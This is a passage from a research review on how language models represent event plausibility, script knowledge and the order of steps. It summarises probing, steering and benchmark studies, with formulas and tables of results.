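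The classifier's poor results in the second experiment are harder to reconcile with the other results. They count against the claim that the state at the end of a sentence contains a simple marker for the agent that works the same way in every construction. None of the later studies supports that claim. Zhang and McCoy used only one construction, and when McCoy and colleagues used many, positions fitted better than grammatical functions. The formula could represent agents and patients as well as it represents positions, so researchers still have to show which roles a model represents this way.

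A sensible next experiment would fit the formula to Denning and colleagues' 12 constructions in a recent model, once with positions as roles and once with agent and patient as roles. It would read the model's states at the nouns as well as at the full stop. Swapping the agent and patient vectors should then reverse who gave the milk to whom in the model's later answers, without changing what was given.

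A participant's script role stays the same across events, even when their role in each event changes. Anna is the agent when she orders, the recipient when the waiter brings her soup, and the agent again when she pays, but she is the customer throughout. A representation of the customer therefore has to persist from one verb to the next, and experiments on single sentences cannot detect it.

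## How models separate typical, unlikely and impossible events

A model can identify who did what to whom in a sentence without representing whether such events happen. "The soup ordered Anna" has a clear agent and patient, but the event it describes could not be part of any restaurant visit. Representing a script therefore also requires information about which participants, tools and places suit each event.

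Psychologists call people's knowledge of common events generalized event knowledge. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) describes it as templates that people acquire by taking part in events, watching them and hearing about them. People use this knowledge as they read. After "Donna used the shampoo to wash her filthy", they expect "hair" rather than "car", even though people also wash cars.

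Researchers often measure this knowledge one role at a time, using thematic fit, which is how well a noun suits a particular role of a particular verb. In an example from *Uncovering Autoregressive LLM Knowledge of Thematic Fit in Event Representation* (Alshemali, Bauer and Marton, 2024), "cat" is a good agent for the verb "eat", "pizza" is a good patient but a poor agent, "fork" is a good instrument, and "restaurant" is a good location.

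Whole events come in grades of plausibility. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, distinguish four, using the example of someone chilling a drink:

| Chilling a drink using | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ice | Probable | Possible and common |
| snow | Improbable | Possible but not common |
| fire | Impossible | Breaks a law of nature, but could happen in a world with other laws |
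| yesterday | Inconceivable | Makes no sense in any world |

The last sentence breaks a selectional restriction, a requirement that a verb places on its participants. Only a physical thing can be used to chill a drink, and yesterday isn't one. Researchers use the labels inconsistently. "The laptop bought the teacher" also breaks a selectional restriction, since buyers have to be animate. Lepori and colleagues therefore class it as inconceivable, but most other researchers call it impossible.

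### The probability of a sentence

The simplest way to test a language model's event knowledge is to compare the probabilities it assigns to sentences. A model that reads from left to right gives each token $w_i$ a probability based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the sentence, and researchers usually add up their logarithms instead, because the products get very small:

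$$\log P(\text{sentence}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

This number depends on much more than plausibility. Longer sentences tend to score lower because each extra token multiplies the score by a number below one. Rare words also lower the score, so a sentence about a milliner will usually score below the same sentence about a teacher. Words related to the topic raise the score.

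Kauf and colleagues measured how much these other influences affect models' scores. They compared two wordings of the same event, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer". People's plausibility ratings for the two wordings correlated at 0.90, but the models' scores correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56. They also compared each sentence with a version that swapped its participants, such as "The laptop bought the teacher". The models' scores for these two versions correlated at 0.57 to 0.95 because both contained the same words, but people's ratings showed no such pattern.

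Sentence length and word frequency also affect the scores, so researchers usually compare two sentences that differ as little as possible and check only which one scores higher. If both sentences contain the same words, these effects largely cancel out.

### The gap between impossible and unlikely

Kauf and colleagues did this with five models that were current between 2018 and 2023, the largest with 30 billion parameters. They counted a pair as correct if the plausible sentence got the higher score:

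| Example pair | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | 1.00 | 0.93–0.98 |
| The actor won the award / The actor won the battle | 0.99 | 0.86–0.93 |
| The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | 0.95 | 0.74–0.84 |

The models almost always got the laptop pairs right. They made many more mistakes when the worse event was merely unlikely, as when a boy tutors his nanny. The perfect human score is slightly inflated, because Kauf and colleagues excluded participants whose ratings did not clearly separate the possible and impossible laptop-type sentences. But that exclusion does not explain the gap between the models' scores in the first and last rows.

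Simple word association is enough to get most of the laptop pairs right. One comparison system, which looks up the nouns that typically fill each role of a verb in a large collection of parsed text, scored 0.90 on these pairs but no better than chance on the nanny pairs. Larger language models did better on the nanny pairs than smaller ones, so they had learned something that this system had not.

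Kauf and colleagues suggest two reasons why models separate impossible events from possible ones better than unlikely events from likely ones. Selectional restrictions are easy to learn from text because sentences that violate them, such as one in which a laptop buys something, almost never appear. Reporting bias makes likely and unlikely events harder to tell apart, since writers leave out so many ordinary events that unlikely ones may appear in text about as often.

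They also trained probes on the models' hidden states to tell plausible sentences from implausible ones. The probes worked best in the middle and late layers, and again did better on laptop pairs than on nanny pairs. A probe trained on laptop pairs was less accurate on nanny pairs, which suggests that it had partly learned to detect broken selectional restrictions. Probes trained on both active and passive sentences handled both, but those trained only on active sentences did badly on passive ones, so part of the signal was tied to sentence form.

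### Related words that mislead

In most of these tests, the possible event was also the typical one, so a model could get the right answer by tracking typicality, without distinguishing possible events from impossible ones. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) varied possibility and typicality separately, and also varied how closely the final word was related to the rest of the sentence.

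One of their sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the". A doctor is the typical ending. A patient or a guest could in principle discover a cure, but "guest" has little to do with diseases. Medication and stamps cannot discover anything, but "medication" fits the topic. Michaelov and colleagues ran 154 English sentence pairs of each kind through dozens of models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. They recorded how often the possible sentence got the higher probability, where chance is 0.50:

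| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Lowest to highest model score |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 0.96–1.00 |
| doctor | medication | 0.86–0.98 |
| patient | stamp | 0.87–0.99 |
| patient | medication | 0.69–0.79 |
| guest | stamp | 0.68–0.85 |
| guest | medication | 0.17–0.43 |

In the last row, every model scored far below chance, which means the models systematically gave the related word a higher probability even though it made the event impossible. In Mandarin, scores on the same comparison ranged from 0.22 to 0.50.

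Michaelov and colleagues followed ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. Scores on the other English comparisons generally rose, but scores on the guest and medication comparison never rose above chance at any model size.

This is strong evidence against using sentence probability to measure what a model has learned about events, but weaker evidence that the model hasn't learned it. Training rewards a model for predicting text, and text usually stays on topic, so "medication" may be a reasonable prediction after "cure" and "disease" regardless of what the model has learned about who can discover things. Researchers have to look at the hidden states to find out whether it has learned this.

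### Finding a direction for plausibility

Lepori and colleagues looked for directions in the hidden states that separate the four categories, which they call modal difference vectors. To find the one that separates probable from impossible events, they proceeded as follows:

1. Take many pairs of sentences that differ only in what makes one probable and the other impossible, such as chilling a drink with ice and with fire.
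2. Run each sentence through the model and record the hidden state at the final full stop, in one layer.
3. Subtract the impossible sentence's state from the probable sentence's state.
4. Average these differences over all $n$ pairs to get a single direction:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{prob}} - h_i^{\text{imp}}\right)$$

5. For a new pair, compute $h \cdot \bar{v}$ for each sentence, and label the one with the higher value as probable.

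As a toy example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers. The drink sentences have states (4, 3) for ice and (5, 1) for fire, and two sentences about baking a cake have (−2, 2) for an oven and (−3, 0) for a freezer. Subtracting the implausible state from the plausible one in each pair gives (−1, 2) and (1, 2), which average to (0, 2). The differences in the first number depend on the particular words and cancel out, while the second number is consistently higher for the plausible sentence. For a new pair with states (6, 1) and (2, −1), the dot products with (0, 2) are 2 and −2, so the first sentence is the probable one.

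This method is less flexible than an ordinary probe, so it has little capacity to memorise particular sentences. Only the average and the layer depend on the data. Lepori and colleagues chose the layer by testing on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

The researchers built all the directions from one dataset, whose sentences are about equally common in natural text across the four categories. Its impossible events break physical laws, and its inconceivable ones use an abstract noun where the verb needs a physical thing, as in baking a cake inside a sigh. They then tested the directions on three other datasets with different kinds of violation. One included biological impossibilities, such as someone being born with two wings. The other two contained inanimate agents and came from sentence collections that Kauf and colleagues and Michaelov and colleagues had used.

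#### Results in larger and smaller models

The tests covered eleven models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. In the five with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions separated every pair of categories in the three test datasets at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. They also did better than random directions and the main directions of variation in the model's states for ordinary text.

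Results were mixed in the six smaller models, where sentence probability separated probable events from inconceivable ones better than the learned directions did. A direction learned from examples like a cake inside a sigh did not reliably carry over to examples like a laptop buying a teacher, so these models seem to have had no single direction for broken selectional restrictions. The change near 2 billion parameters may not be due only to size, because four of the six smaller models belong to the GPT-2 family from 2019, which was trained on older and much smaller datasets.

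None of the comparison methods was a text-only baseline. Two sets of deliberately misleading pairs partly make up for this:

| Kind of pair | Possible event | Event with an inanimate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same words, different order | The teacher bought the laptop | The laptop bought the teacher |
| Related word in the wrong sentence | The scientific research was funded by the traveler | The scientific research was funded by the microscope |

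Counting words can't separate the reordered pairs, because both sentences contain the same words, and in the related-word pairs, word relatedness favors the wrong sentence. In the larger models, the directions reliably separated both kinds of pair, while every other method reliably separated at most one. Sentence probability did well on the reordered pairs but was systematically wrong on the related-word pairs, as Michaelov and colleagues had found.

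Together, the two kinds of pair also show that the direction reflects how the last noun fits the event, rather than just whether it names a person. A direction that recorded only whether the noun names a person would classify the microscope pair correctly, because travelers are people and microscopes are not. But it would misclassify the laptop pair, where the possible event ends with a thing and the other ends with a person.

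This largely answers the challenge from Michaelov and colleagues. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.17 in their hardest comparison, the lowest of any model, yet it is one of the five larger models in which Lepori and colleagues found directions that separate these kinds of events. Its hidden states contained information that its sentence probabilities did not reflect.

#### The order in which distinctions appear

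The distinctions emerged in the same order as models grew larger, from earlier to later layers, and during training, which Lepori and colleagues tracked in OLMo 2 7B. Models first separated inconceivable events from the others, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. So a model at an intermediate stage could separate ice (probable) from both fire (impossible) and snow (improbable) before it could reliably separate snow from fire.

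Young children also have trouble distinguishing improbable events from impossible ones. This similarity need not mean that models and children learn in the same way, since almost any learner picks up coarse differences more easily than fine ones. The order also fits the gap Kauf and colleagues found, where violations of selectional restrictions were easier to detect.

#### Matching human disagreement

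People do not always agree on what is possible. If a model's directions reflect plausibility itself, sentences people disagree about should fall between the categories. To test this, Lepori and colleagues described each sentence by its position along three directions: probable to improbable, improbable to impossible, and impossible to inconceivable. They trained a simple classifier to predict from these three positions what share of people would choose each category, always testing it on a sentence it had not seen.

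The three directions predicted people's answers better than sentence probability, random directions or the main directions of variation. They also did better at predicting which sentences people would disagree about. These are their examples from Gemma 2 9B, with the share of people who called the event possible:

| Someone is about to | People | Predicted from directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
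|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The three sentences have almost the same wording and barely differ in probability, but the directions rank them correctly, with the disputed case in the middle.

Lepori and colleagues also compared the directions with people's ratings of other sentences. The direction from probable to improbable tracked how likely people thought an event was, and the direction from impossible to inconceivable tracked how easy they found a sentence to picture. The researchers suggest that people may use imagination to tell impossible events from inconceivable ones. But the second direction may partly reflect whether a noun is concrete, because the inconceivable sentences used to build it contain abstract nouns such as "sigh", which are hard to picture.

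#### A first attempt at steering

These results show that plausibility can be decoded. Lepori and colleagues tested whether it also affects what a model writes by adding the directions to the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B as the models completed 30 sentence openings. Without this steering, Gemma completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". Steering towards impossible events produced "song" and "video game", and steering towards inconceivable ones produced "smile".

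Steering worked less well with other openings. Llama completed "Someone hit the ball with a" with "bat" and "club" even when steered towards inconceivable events. As an overall measure, Lepori and colleagues computed how unlikely the steered text was under the unsteered model. As they had predicted, the text became less likely as the steering target moved from improbable to impossible to inconceivable events.

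The measure is weak because Lepori and colleagues did not report a comparison with random directions of the same size. The order could also arise because the direction for inconceivable events is longer and so changes the states more. They call the evidence preliminary. A better test would have people sort the steered sentences into the four categories and check that the text stayed fluent and on topic.

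### Graded plausibility in newer models

Tests of models' answers now also examine finer distinctions. Alshemali and colleagues tested thematic fit by asking models to rate combinations such as "restaurant" as a location for eating, then comparing the models' rankings with human ratings. GPT-4 Turbo's best correlations on four datasets ranged from 0.59 to 0.70. This is close to the practical limit, since agreement among people suggests a ceiling between the mid-0.60s and the mid-0.70s. Two small open models reached at most 0.51.

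People's ratings of instruments were spread almost evenly over the scale. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings depended heavily on how the question was asked. They clustered near the two ends when the model saw only the verb, noun and role, but nearly all were above 0.8 when it first wrote sentences containing them and then rated those sentences.

Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026), in *STRIVE*, tested four grades of plausibility within a single scene. In one example, someone is catching a soccer ball with their hands on the soccer field, and only the agent changes:

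| Agent | Intended grade |
|---|---|
| Goalie | Clearly plausible |
| Referee | Somewhat plausible |
| Hockey player | Somewhat implausible |
| Ballerina | Clearly implausible |

Eight people rated 120 such sentences. Their agreement with one another, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.529, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.1's agreement with the same people was 0.530, so it was about as good a judge as another person.

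Borderline cases remained difficult, and even the best model put only 57% of the "somewhat implausible" sentences in the intended grade. People rated these sentences 2.58 on average, near the midpoint of a scale from 1 (clearly plausible) to 4 (clearly implausible). They also disagreed about them more than about any other grade, so part of the models' difficulty comes from the category itself being unclear.

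Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Hey, guess what*, which studied everyday events that are all quite possible but not equally typical. For example, people who thank their boss usually mean it and are seldom in tears. The researchers collected 2,354 situations, each with one typical and one less typical follow-up, and asked people and ten models how likely each follow-up was in general. Each model answered in up to three ways, which gave 28 combinations of model and answering method.

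Only GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode on had a kappa above 0.4 with people's answers for both typical (0.43) and atypical (0.51) follow-ups. Many of the models' answers changed when the same question came up in a short dialogue about a named person. Only GPT-5.4 with reasoning gave the same answer more than 80% of the time for both kinds of event.

This weakness also affected how models interpreted conversation. If a friend says "Anahita thanked her boss. And hey, guess what, she meant it!", people tend to infer that Anahita does not usually mean it, since otherwise there would be no reason to mention it. This inference depends on knowing that people usually mean it when they thank someone. Only six of the 28 set-ups reliably drew both this inference and the opposite one, that an unusual event is more common for Anahita than expected. Four of the six were larger models that reasoned step by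 step before answering.

### Why the results differ

Lepori and colleagues found good information about plausibility in models with a few billion parameters, while Chi and colleagues found that much larger models agreed poorly with people. Several differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy.

The distinctions here were finer than those Lepori and colleagues tested. Chilling a drink with snow is odd, but both follow-ups about thanking one's boss are fairly ordinary. Lepori and colleagues found that coarse distinctions appear first, so it would be unsurprising if a model had learned the coarser ones but not these. The subject matter also differs, and how people feel and behave may be harder to learn from text than what cools a drink.

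The tasks also differed. Lepori and colleagues' task required only ranking two matched sentences correctly, while Chi and colleagues' task required judging whether a single event was likely or unlikely, which takes a cut-off. People ranked the typical follow-up above the other in 80% of the generated cases, but called the typical one likely and the other unlikely in only 36%. A model could rank events much as people do but have a different cut-off for "likely".

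Kappa can exaggerate such disagreement. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Chi and colleagues computed kappa separately for typical and atypical follow-ups, so within each group one answer may have been far more common than the other. Suppose people and a model each call 90 of 100 typical events likely, and agree on 88 of the 100. Chance agreement is then $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, and kappa is only $0.06 / 0.18 \approx 0.33$. But this imbalance would not explain why models changed their answers when the wording changed.

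Models may have more information in their hidden states than their answers show. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) found a small case of this with logical coherence. Gemma 3 4B classified 85 statements, some of them contradictory, such as one describing a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. Its answers separated coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.67, where chance is 0.50. A probe on its hidden states reached 0.79, while text-only baselines got no higher than 0.54. However, the coherent statements were all written as controls, so the probe may have picked up some other difference between them and the rest.

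Researchers could test whether this explains the results of Chi and colleagues, because several of the models they tested are open. They could take the direction from probable to improbable in one of these models and check whether it ranks "means it" above "is in tears", and whether the ranking stays the same when the question is about Anahita rather than people in general. If the direction passes both checks, the weakness lies in how models turn stored information into answers. Otherwise, the directions that Lepori and colleagues found are too coarse for everyday typicality.

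### From plausible events to scripts

This event knowledge covers part of what a schema does. Selectional restrictions work like Minsky's slots, which accept only certain kinds of filler. Graded plausibility resembles the distribution of likely values that Rumelhart and Ortony gave each slot. There is also some evidence that filling one slot changes which fillers are likely in the others. Winning a battle is typical of a general but not of an actor, so a system has to use the agent, verb and patient together to prefer "The actor won the award" to "The actor won the battle".

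But a script also needs order, and judgements of single events cannot supply it. Consider a system that scores a story by adding up the plausibility of its events:

$$S = \sum_{i} \text{plausibility}(e_i)$$

"Anna ordered soup", "the waiter brought the soup", "Anna ate the soup" and "Anna paid" are all typical events. The system would give the same score to all $4! = 24$ orderings of them, including those in which Anna eats the soup before anyone brings it. It could therefore score every individual event correctly without having a restaurant script.

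It would also miss unstated steps. A plausibility judgement needs someone to mention the event first, so knowing that people often eat soup isn't enough to infer that Anna ate hers.

What is typical also depends on the script. Cooking one's own dinner is normal at home but odd for a customer in a restaurant. The questions about thanking one's boss come closest to testing this, since answering them means judging one event in light of another, but they involve only two events and tested only the models' outputs. If a model uses scripts, the same sentence about cooking should score lower on its plausibility directions in a restaurant story than in a story about an evening at home.

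## The order of steps and the events still to come

Schank and Abelson's program used scripts that people had written by hand, with the steps already in order. Later researchers tried to extract such sequences from ordinary text. Once large language models existed, researchers asked whether the models had already learned these sequences.

### Learning scripts from text

Nathanael Chambers and Dan Jurafsky published the best-known early method in 2008. As Sancheti and Rudinger describe it, the method reduces each event to a verb and the grammatical relation that links the verb to a participant. Anna's visit becomes "order, subject", "eat, subject" and "pay, subject", with Anna as the participant in all three. Chambers and Jurafsky called a partly ordered set of such events a narrative chain.

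To find events that belong together, they used pointwise mutual information, which is high when two events share a participant more often than chance would predict:

$$\text{PMI}(a, b) = \log \frac{p(a, b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose ordering makes up 1% of all events in a collection of texts and eating makes up 2%. If the two were unrelated, they would form about 0.02% of the pairs that share a participant. If they form 0.2%, that is 10 times the expected share, so the PMI is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. This value links ordering with eating, but it is the same whichever event comes first, so Chambers and Jurafsky needed a separate classifier to determine the order.

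They tested the chains by removing one event, such as eating from "order, eat, pay", and having the system rank candidates for the gap. This test, called the narrative cloze, is a weak test of script knowledge because a system can fill many gaps by association alone. It also closely resembles the task language models are trained on. Sancheti and Rudinger therefore asked models to write whole scripts.

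Sancheti and Rudinger tried 16 prompts on three models of the time. BART and T5 returned no events. GPT-2 wrote one script for baking a cake in which serving the cake was step three and moving it to the oven was step six. It did better when the prompt supplied the first two steps, but it still repeated itself, and one list included adding flour by hand many times. Further training on scripts written by people improved the results, as did a clean-up stage that removed irrelevant and repeated steps and corrected the order. In that stage they deleted only exact copies, because a classifier trained to spot paraphrases had treated "open a faucet" and "close a faucet" as the same step. The two phrases have nearly all the same associations, but swapping them would make a script wrong.

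Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Script Knowledge from Pre-Trained Models*, split script knowledge into three tasks for BERT. For the order task, they put a blank between two steps, such as putting clothes in a dryer and turning it on, and checked whether BERT gave "before" or "after" the higher probability. They then assembled these judgements into a full sequence. All scores are out of 100:

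| Task | Measure | BERT as released | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out the steps that belong to a script | F1 | 1.2 | 38.5 |
| Pick the first step | Accuracy | 18.3 | 21.7 |
| Put the steps in order | ROUGE-L | 63.8 | 62.9 |

Jin and colleagues concluded that BERT had learned the order of steps well but had barely learned which steps belong or come first. The claim about order is weaker than the score suggests, because even a random order will match to some extent. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both versions, even with gaps. Counted by whole steps, random orders score 60 on average for four steps and 47 for eight. These figures are only a rough guide because the published scores count words, but Jin and colleagues give no score for random orders. The membership result may understate what BERT learned, since it depended on BERT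 choosing between the single words "include" and "except".

### How well current models order steps

These studies tested what BERT and GPT-2 produced, and both models date from before 2020. A much more recent measurement comes from Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepBench*, who took 6,885 procedures from the how-to website wikiHow and set 12 models several tasks on each. These are the results for the two strongest models and the weakest at ordering, as percentages:

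| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the last step from four options | 75.7 | 78.8 | 21.6 |
| Choose a missing step from four options | 73.6 | 78.2 | 26.3 |
| Find a step that belongs to another procedure | 66.5 | 71.1 | 48.0 |
| Put shuffled steps in exactly the right order | 63.0 | 58.7 | 16.0 |
| Write a whole procedure that would work | 92.1 | 84.5 | 53.6 |

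The wrong options in the first two tasks included a step from another procedure that was very close in meaning to the right answer, so a model could not rely on topic alone. Ordering was the hardest task for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of procedures it ordered correctly fell with length, from 86.8% for those with two steps to 33.1% for those with nine or more.

Still, 33.1% is far above chance, since nine steps have 362,880 possible orders. The scoring is also strict. Some steps depend on earlier ones, but others can go in either order, and a model gets no credit for a different order that works just as well. The reference answers also have faults. A majority of human judges accepted only 81.5% of 200 sampled procedures as correct. In the longest procedures, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were usually close to the reference even when they did not match it exactly. *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered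 Procedural Steps* (Anika and Miah, 2025) found the same pattern in five older models that had to reorder recipes.

The writing task is graded more leniently. Under the standard it takes from *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), a procedure fails only if it contains an error serious enough to stop someone reaching the goal. One of the paper's examples is a set of instructions for selling a share in an apartment that leaves out a compulsory 30-day wait for the co-owners. Any workable order passes, which probably explains much of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's 92.1% for writing and its 63.0% for ordering. However, a smaller model did the grading, and it agreed with the majority of human judges in only 82.5% of cases.

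Models may have seen these wikiHow pages in training. On 214 procedures published in 2026, average scores on the first three tasks fell by less than 1.5 points, but ordering scores fell by 8.3 and writing scores by 16.2. The newer procedures may also be harder. Chang and colleagues tested memorisation more directly. They added large amounts of their test material to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model, and its score rose by only 3 points.

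Current models can produce and largely order the steps of everyday procedures, including many they are unlikely to have memorised. Rahmani and colleagues did not test the GPT-6 models, which came out later, so the scores may understate what the best models can do. But these results are all behavioural, and a model could produce them in many ways.

### Reading the stage of a story from text embeddings

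If a model follows a script as it reads, its internal activity should record which stage the events have reached. Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025), in *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, came close to testing this, although they were interested in people. They asked 1,100 participants to tell the story of Cinderella and to describe a typical daily routine. Their method, VECTOR, has three steps:

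1. A language model divides each account into short statements, such as "Cinderella lives with her stepsisters".
2. An OpenAI embedding model turns each statement into a list of 1,536 numbers.
3. A simple classifier uses the numbers to assign the statement to one of 8 stages of Cinderella or 11 stages of the routine.

The classifiers were right more than 80% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. The stages also fitted how people told the stories. Participants paused longer between statements whose stages were further apart, even after Nour and colleagues controlled for how different the statements were in general meaning.

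However, the high accuracy could come from topic words. "Pumpkin" and "carriage" appear in one part of Cinderella and "slipper" in another, just as "breakfast" goes with the morning and "pyjamas" with the night. A classifier could do well by learning which words go with each stage, without any information about order, because the researchers numbered the stages themselves. The main results don't include a comparison with a classifier that only counts words. The embedding model also received each statement separately, so it could not have kept track of the story.

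The raw embeddings seem to reflect an event's topic more than its stage in the story. "Cinderella wears rags" and "Cinderella wears a ballgown" describe different stages but had a cosine similarity of about 0.75. "Cinderella wears a ballgown" and "A carriage made of food" describe neighbouring events but had a similarity of about 0.25.

Another of their results is harder to explain by words like "pumpkin". Nour and colleagues applied the Cinderella classifiers to the daily routines, and the routine classifiers to Cinderella. The assigned stages still tended to move forwards as each account went on. They also identified a component of the embeddings that changed in the same way over both kinds of account. This component distinguished the beginnings of unrelated short stories from their endings 62.9% of the time, where chance is 50%.

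This is evidence of something general about beginnings and endings, but the effect is modest and ordinary word use could still produce it. Stories often open by saying who someone is and where they live, and often close with people going home, going to bed or being happy. A direction that separates openings from endings also lacks most of what a script contains. It could place waking up before going to bed, but it probably wouldn't help much in deciding whether a customer orders before the waiter brings the food.

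### Predicting events before the model writes them

A model that writes a story produces its hidden states before the later events exist as text, so they may reveal what is coming. For the story experiment described earlier, Jung and colleagues gave OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models of 24 to 32 billion parameters the prompt "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. GPT-6 Sol then picked out 23,355 main events, about 12 per story, and labelled each with one or more kinds of change:

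| Kind of change | Meaning | Share of events |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | A character's thoughts, feelings or motives change | 54.5% |
| Social | Relations between characters change | 25.8% |
| World | Something in the surroundings or someone's possessions changes | 58.1% |

The labels are the same for every plot, so a probe can learn from a story about a lighthouse and make predictions about one set in a bakery. In a check of 30 stories, a majority of human judges accepted 91.9% of the events that GPT-6 Sol had picked and 28.6% of the minor actions added as decoys. Agreement on the labels was reasonable to good, with kappa between 0.63 and 0.85.

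Jung and colleagues scored the probes' predictions by average precision, which is high when the events that a probe rates as most likely to have a label really do have it. A constant guess scores the base rate, which is the share of events with that label. The two main text-only baselines took embeddings from a Google model, either of the whole story so far or averaged over its parts. For the next event, the scores averaged over the three kinds of change were:

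| Model | Base rate | Length of story so far | Better of the two main text baselines | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.472 | 0.541 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen | 0.430 | 0.520 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
| Gemma | 0.473 | 0.590 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

The length predictor, which used only the number of sentences and tokens so far, achieved between a quarter and two-fifths of the hidden states' gain over the base rate. Some kinds of event are evidently more common at certain points in these stories, so a probe can improve on the base rate by detecting how much text the model has written, without any information about the plot.

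These are the gains at longer distances for the two models that Jung and colleagues later tried to steer:

| Events ahead | OLMo, over base rate | OLMo, over text | Gemma, over base rate | Gemma, over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.229 | +0.090 | +0.282 | +0.081 |
| 2 | +0.141 | +0.027 | +0.215 | +0.012 |
| 3 | +0.120 | +0.027 | +0.181 | −0.014 |
| 4 | +0.094 | +0.026 | +0.160 | −0.022 |

All the gains over the base rate in this table are statistically significant, and in Gemma they remained so up to nine events ahead. But from the second event onwards, the hidden states did not reliably outperform the text in any of the four models. If two characters have quarrelled, a reader can guess that their relationship will change again at some point, and a probe that makes the same prediction tells us nothing about what this particular model will write.

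The advantage for the next event is more interesting because an average of 344 characters separated one event from the next, so the probes were predicting more than the next word. The hidden states may contain a rough version of what the model is about to write. The embeddings may also contain the same information in a form that a simple classifier can't extract, so a stronger text-only baseline could reduce the advantage.

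#### Steering towards social events

For the steering, Jung and colleagues used the direction that the probe had learned for social events and applied it throughout each new story. In OLMo, they compared 100 stories per condition with unsteered stories that used the same random seeds:

| Result in OLMo | Strength 16, towards | Strength 16, away | Strength 32, towards | Strength 32, away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
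| Change in share of social events (points) | +17.1 | −24.4 | +26.1 | −32.7 |
| Stories that broke down | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Stories with no events | 0 | 4 | 7 | 1 |

At strength 32, steering towards social events also made 8 of the 100 stories disruptively repetitive. Steering with a random direction of the same size lowered the share of social events by 6.6 points at strength 16 and 7.8 at strength 32. The social direction had a much larger effect and could either raise or lower the share, so general disturbance does not explain its effect.

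The steering was not very selective. At strength 16, steering towards social events reduced internal events by 7.0 points and world events by 9.8, while steering away from social events raised internal events by 11.6. Because an event can have several labels, a rise in one kind did not have to lower the others.

In a pilot on Gemma with 30 stories per condition, no steering strength reliably raised the share of social events in one direction and lowered it in the other. At strength 8, steering in either direction lowered the share, and 22 to 29 of the 30 stories broke down. At strengths 16 and 32, every steered story broke down. Gemma may represent upcoming events in a way that the steering direction doesn't capture, or steering may have damaged its writing before any useful effect could appear.

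The OLMo result shows that the direction affects what kinds of events the model writes. It is much weaker evidence that OLMo normally uses a forecast of the next event, because the intervention lasted for the whole story, and constantly pushing a model towards relationships would also produce more social events. A better test would change the state once, at the end of one event, and check whether the next event changes while the rest of the story stays coherent.

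### Planning ahead or leaving useful traces

Even if hidden states contain information about later events, researchers disagree over what this implies about planning. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes information because it will be useful later, even though it does not help predict the next token. With breadcrumbs, the model computes what it needs to predict the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later.

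When a model reads "Anna sat down and opened the menu", representing that she is in a restaurant and has not yet ordered helps it predict the next few words. A probe could use the same information to predict that she will order, eat and pay, even if the model has not represented those later events.

Pre-caching can arise because of how training works. Let $\ell_j$ be the model's error in predicting the token at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the model's weights as it uses them at position $i$. Training follows the gradient of the total error, which has two parts:

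$$\sum_i \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i \;+\; \sum_i \sum_{j > i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The left-hand sum rewards computations at position $i$ that help with the current prediction, and the right-hand sum rewards those that help with later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained some models with only the left-hand sum, which they call myopic training. If a myopic model predicts nearly as well as a normal one, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the normal model's performance.

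They first built an artificial task where planning helps. At each position, a small network receives a random number and usually has to repeat it. Occasionally, it has to apply a wavy function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. This is easy if the network has already computed each value as the number came in, but hard if it has to compute all ten at once. Normally trained networks had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the hard case came up. Myopic networks had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, where always answering zero would give 1.26. Even when only 1% of positions needed the sum, the normally trained network computed the values in advance.

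In ordinary language, by contrast, myopic training only slightly reduced the performance of small models such as GPT-2, which suggests mostly breadcrumbs. The reduction grew with model size and was no longer negligible in Pythia at 2.8 billion parameters. The models that Jung and colleagues studied are about ten times larger, so they may well do some pre-caching, but the study's probes cannot distinguish it from breadcrumbs.

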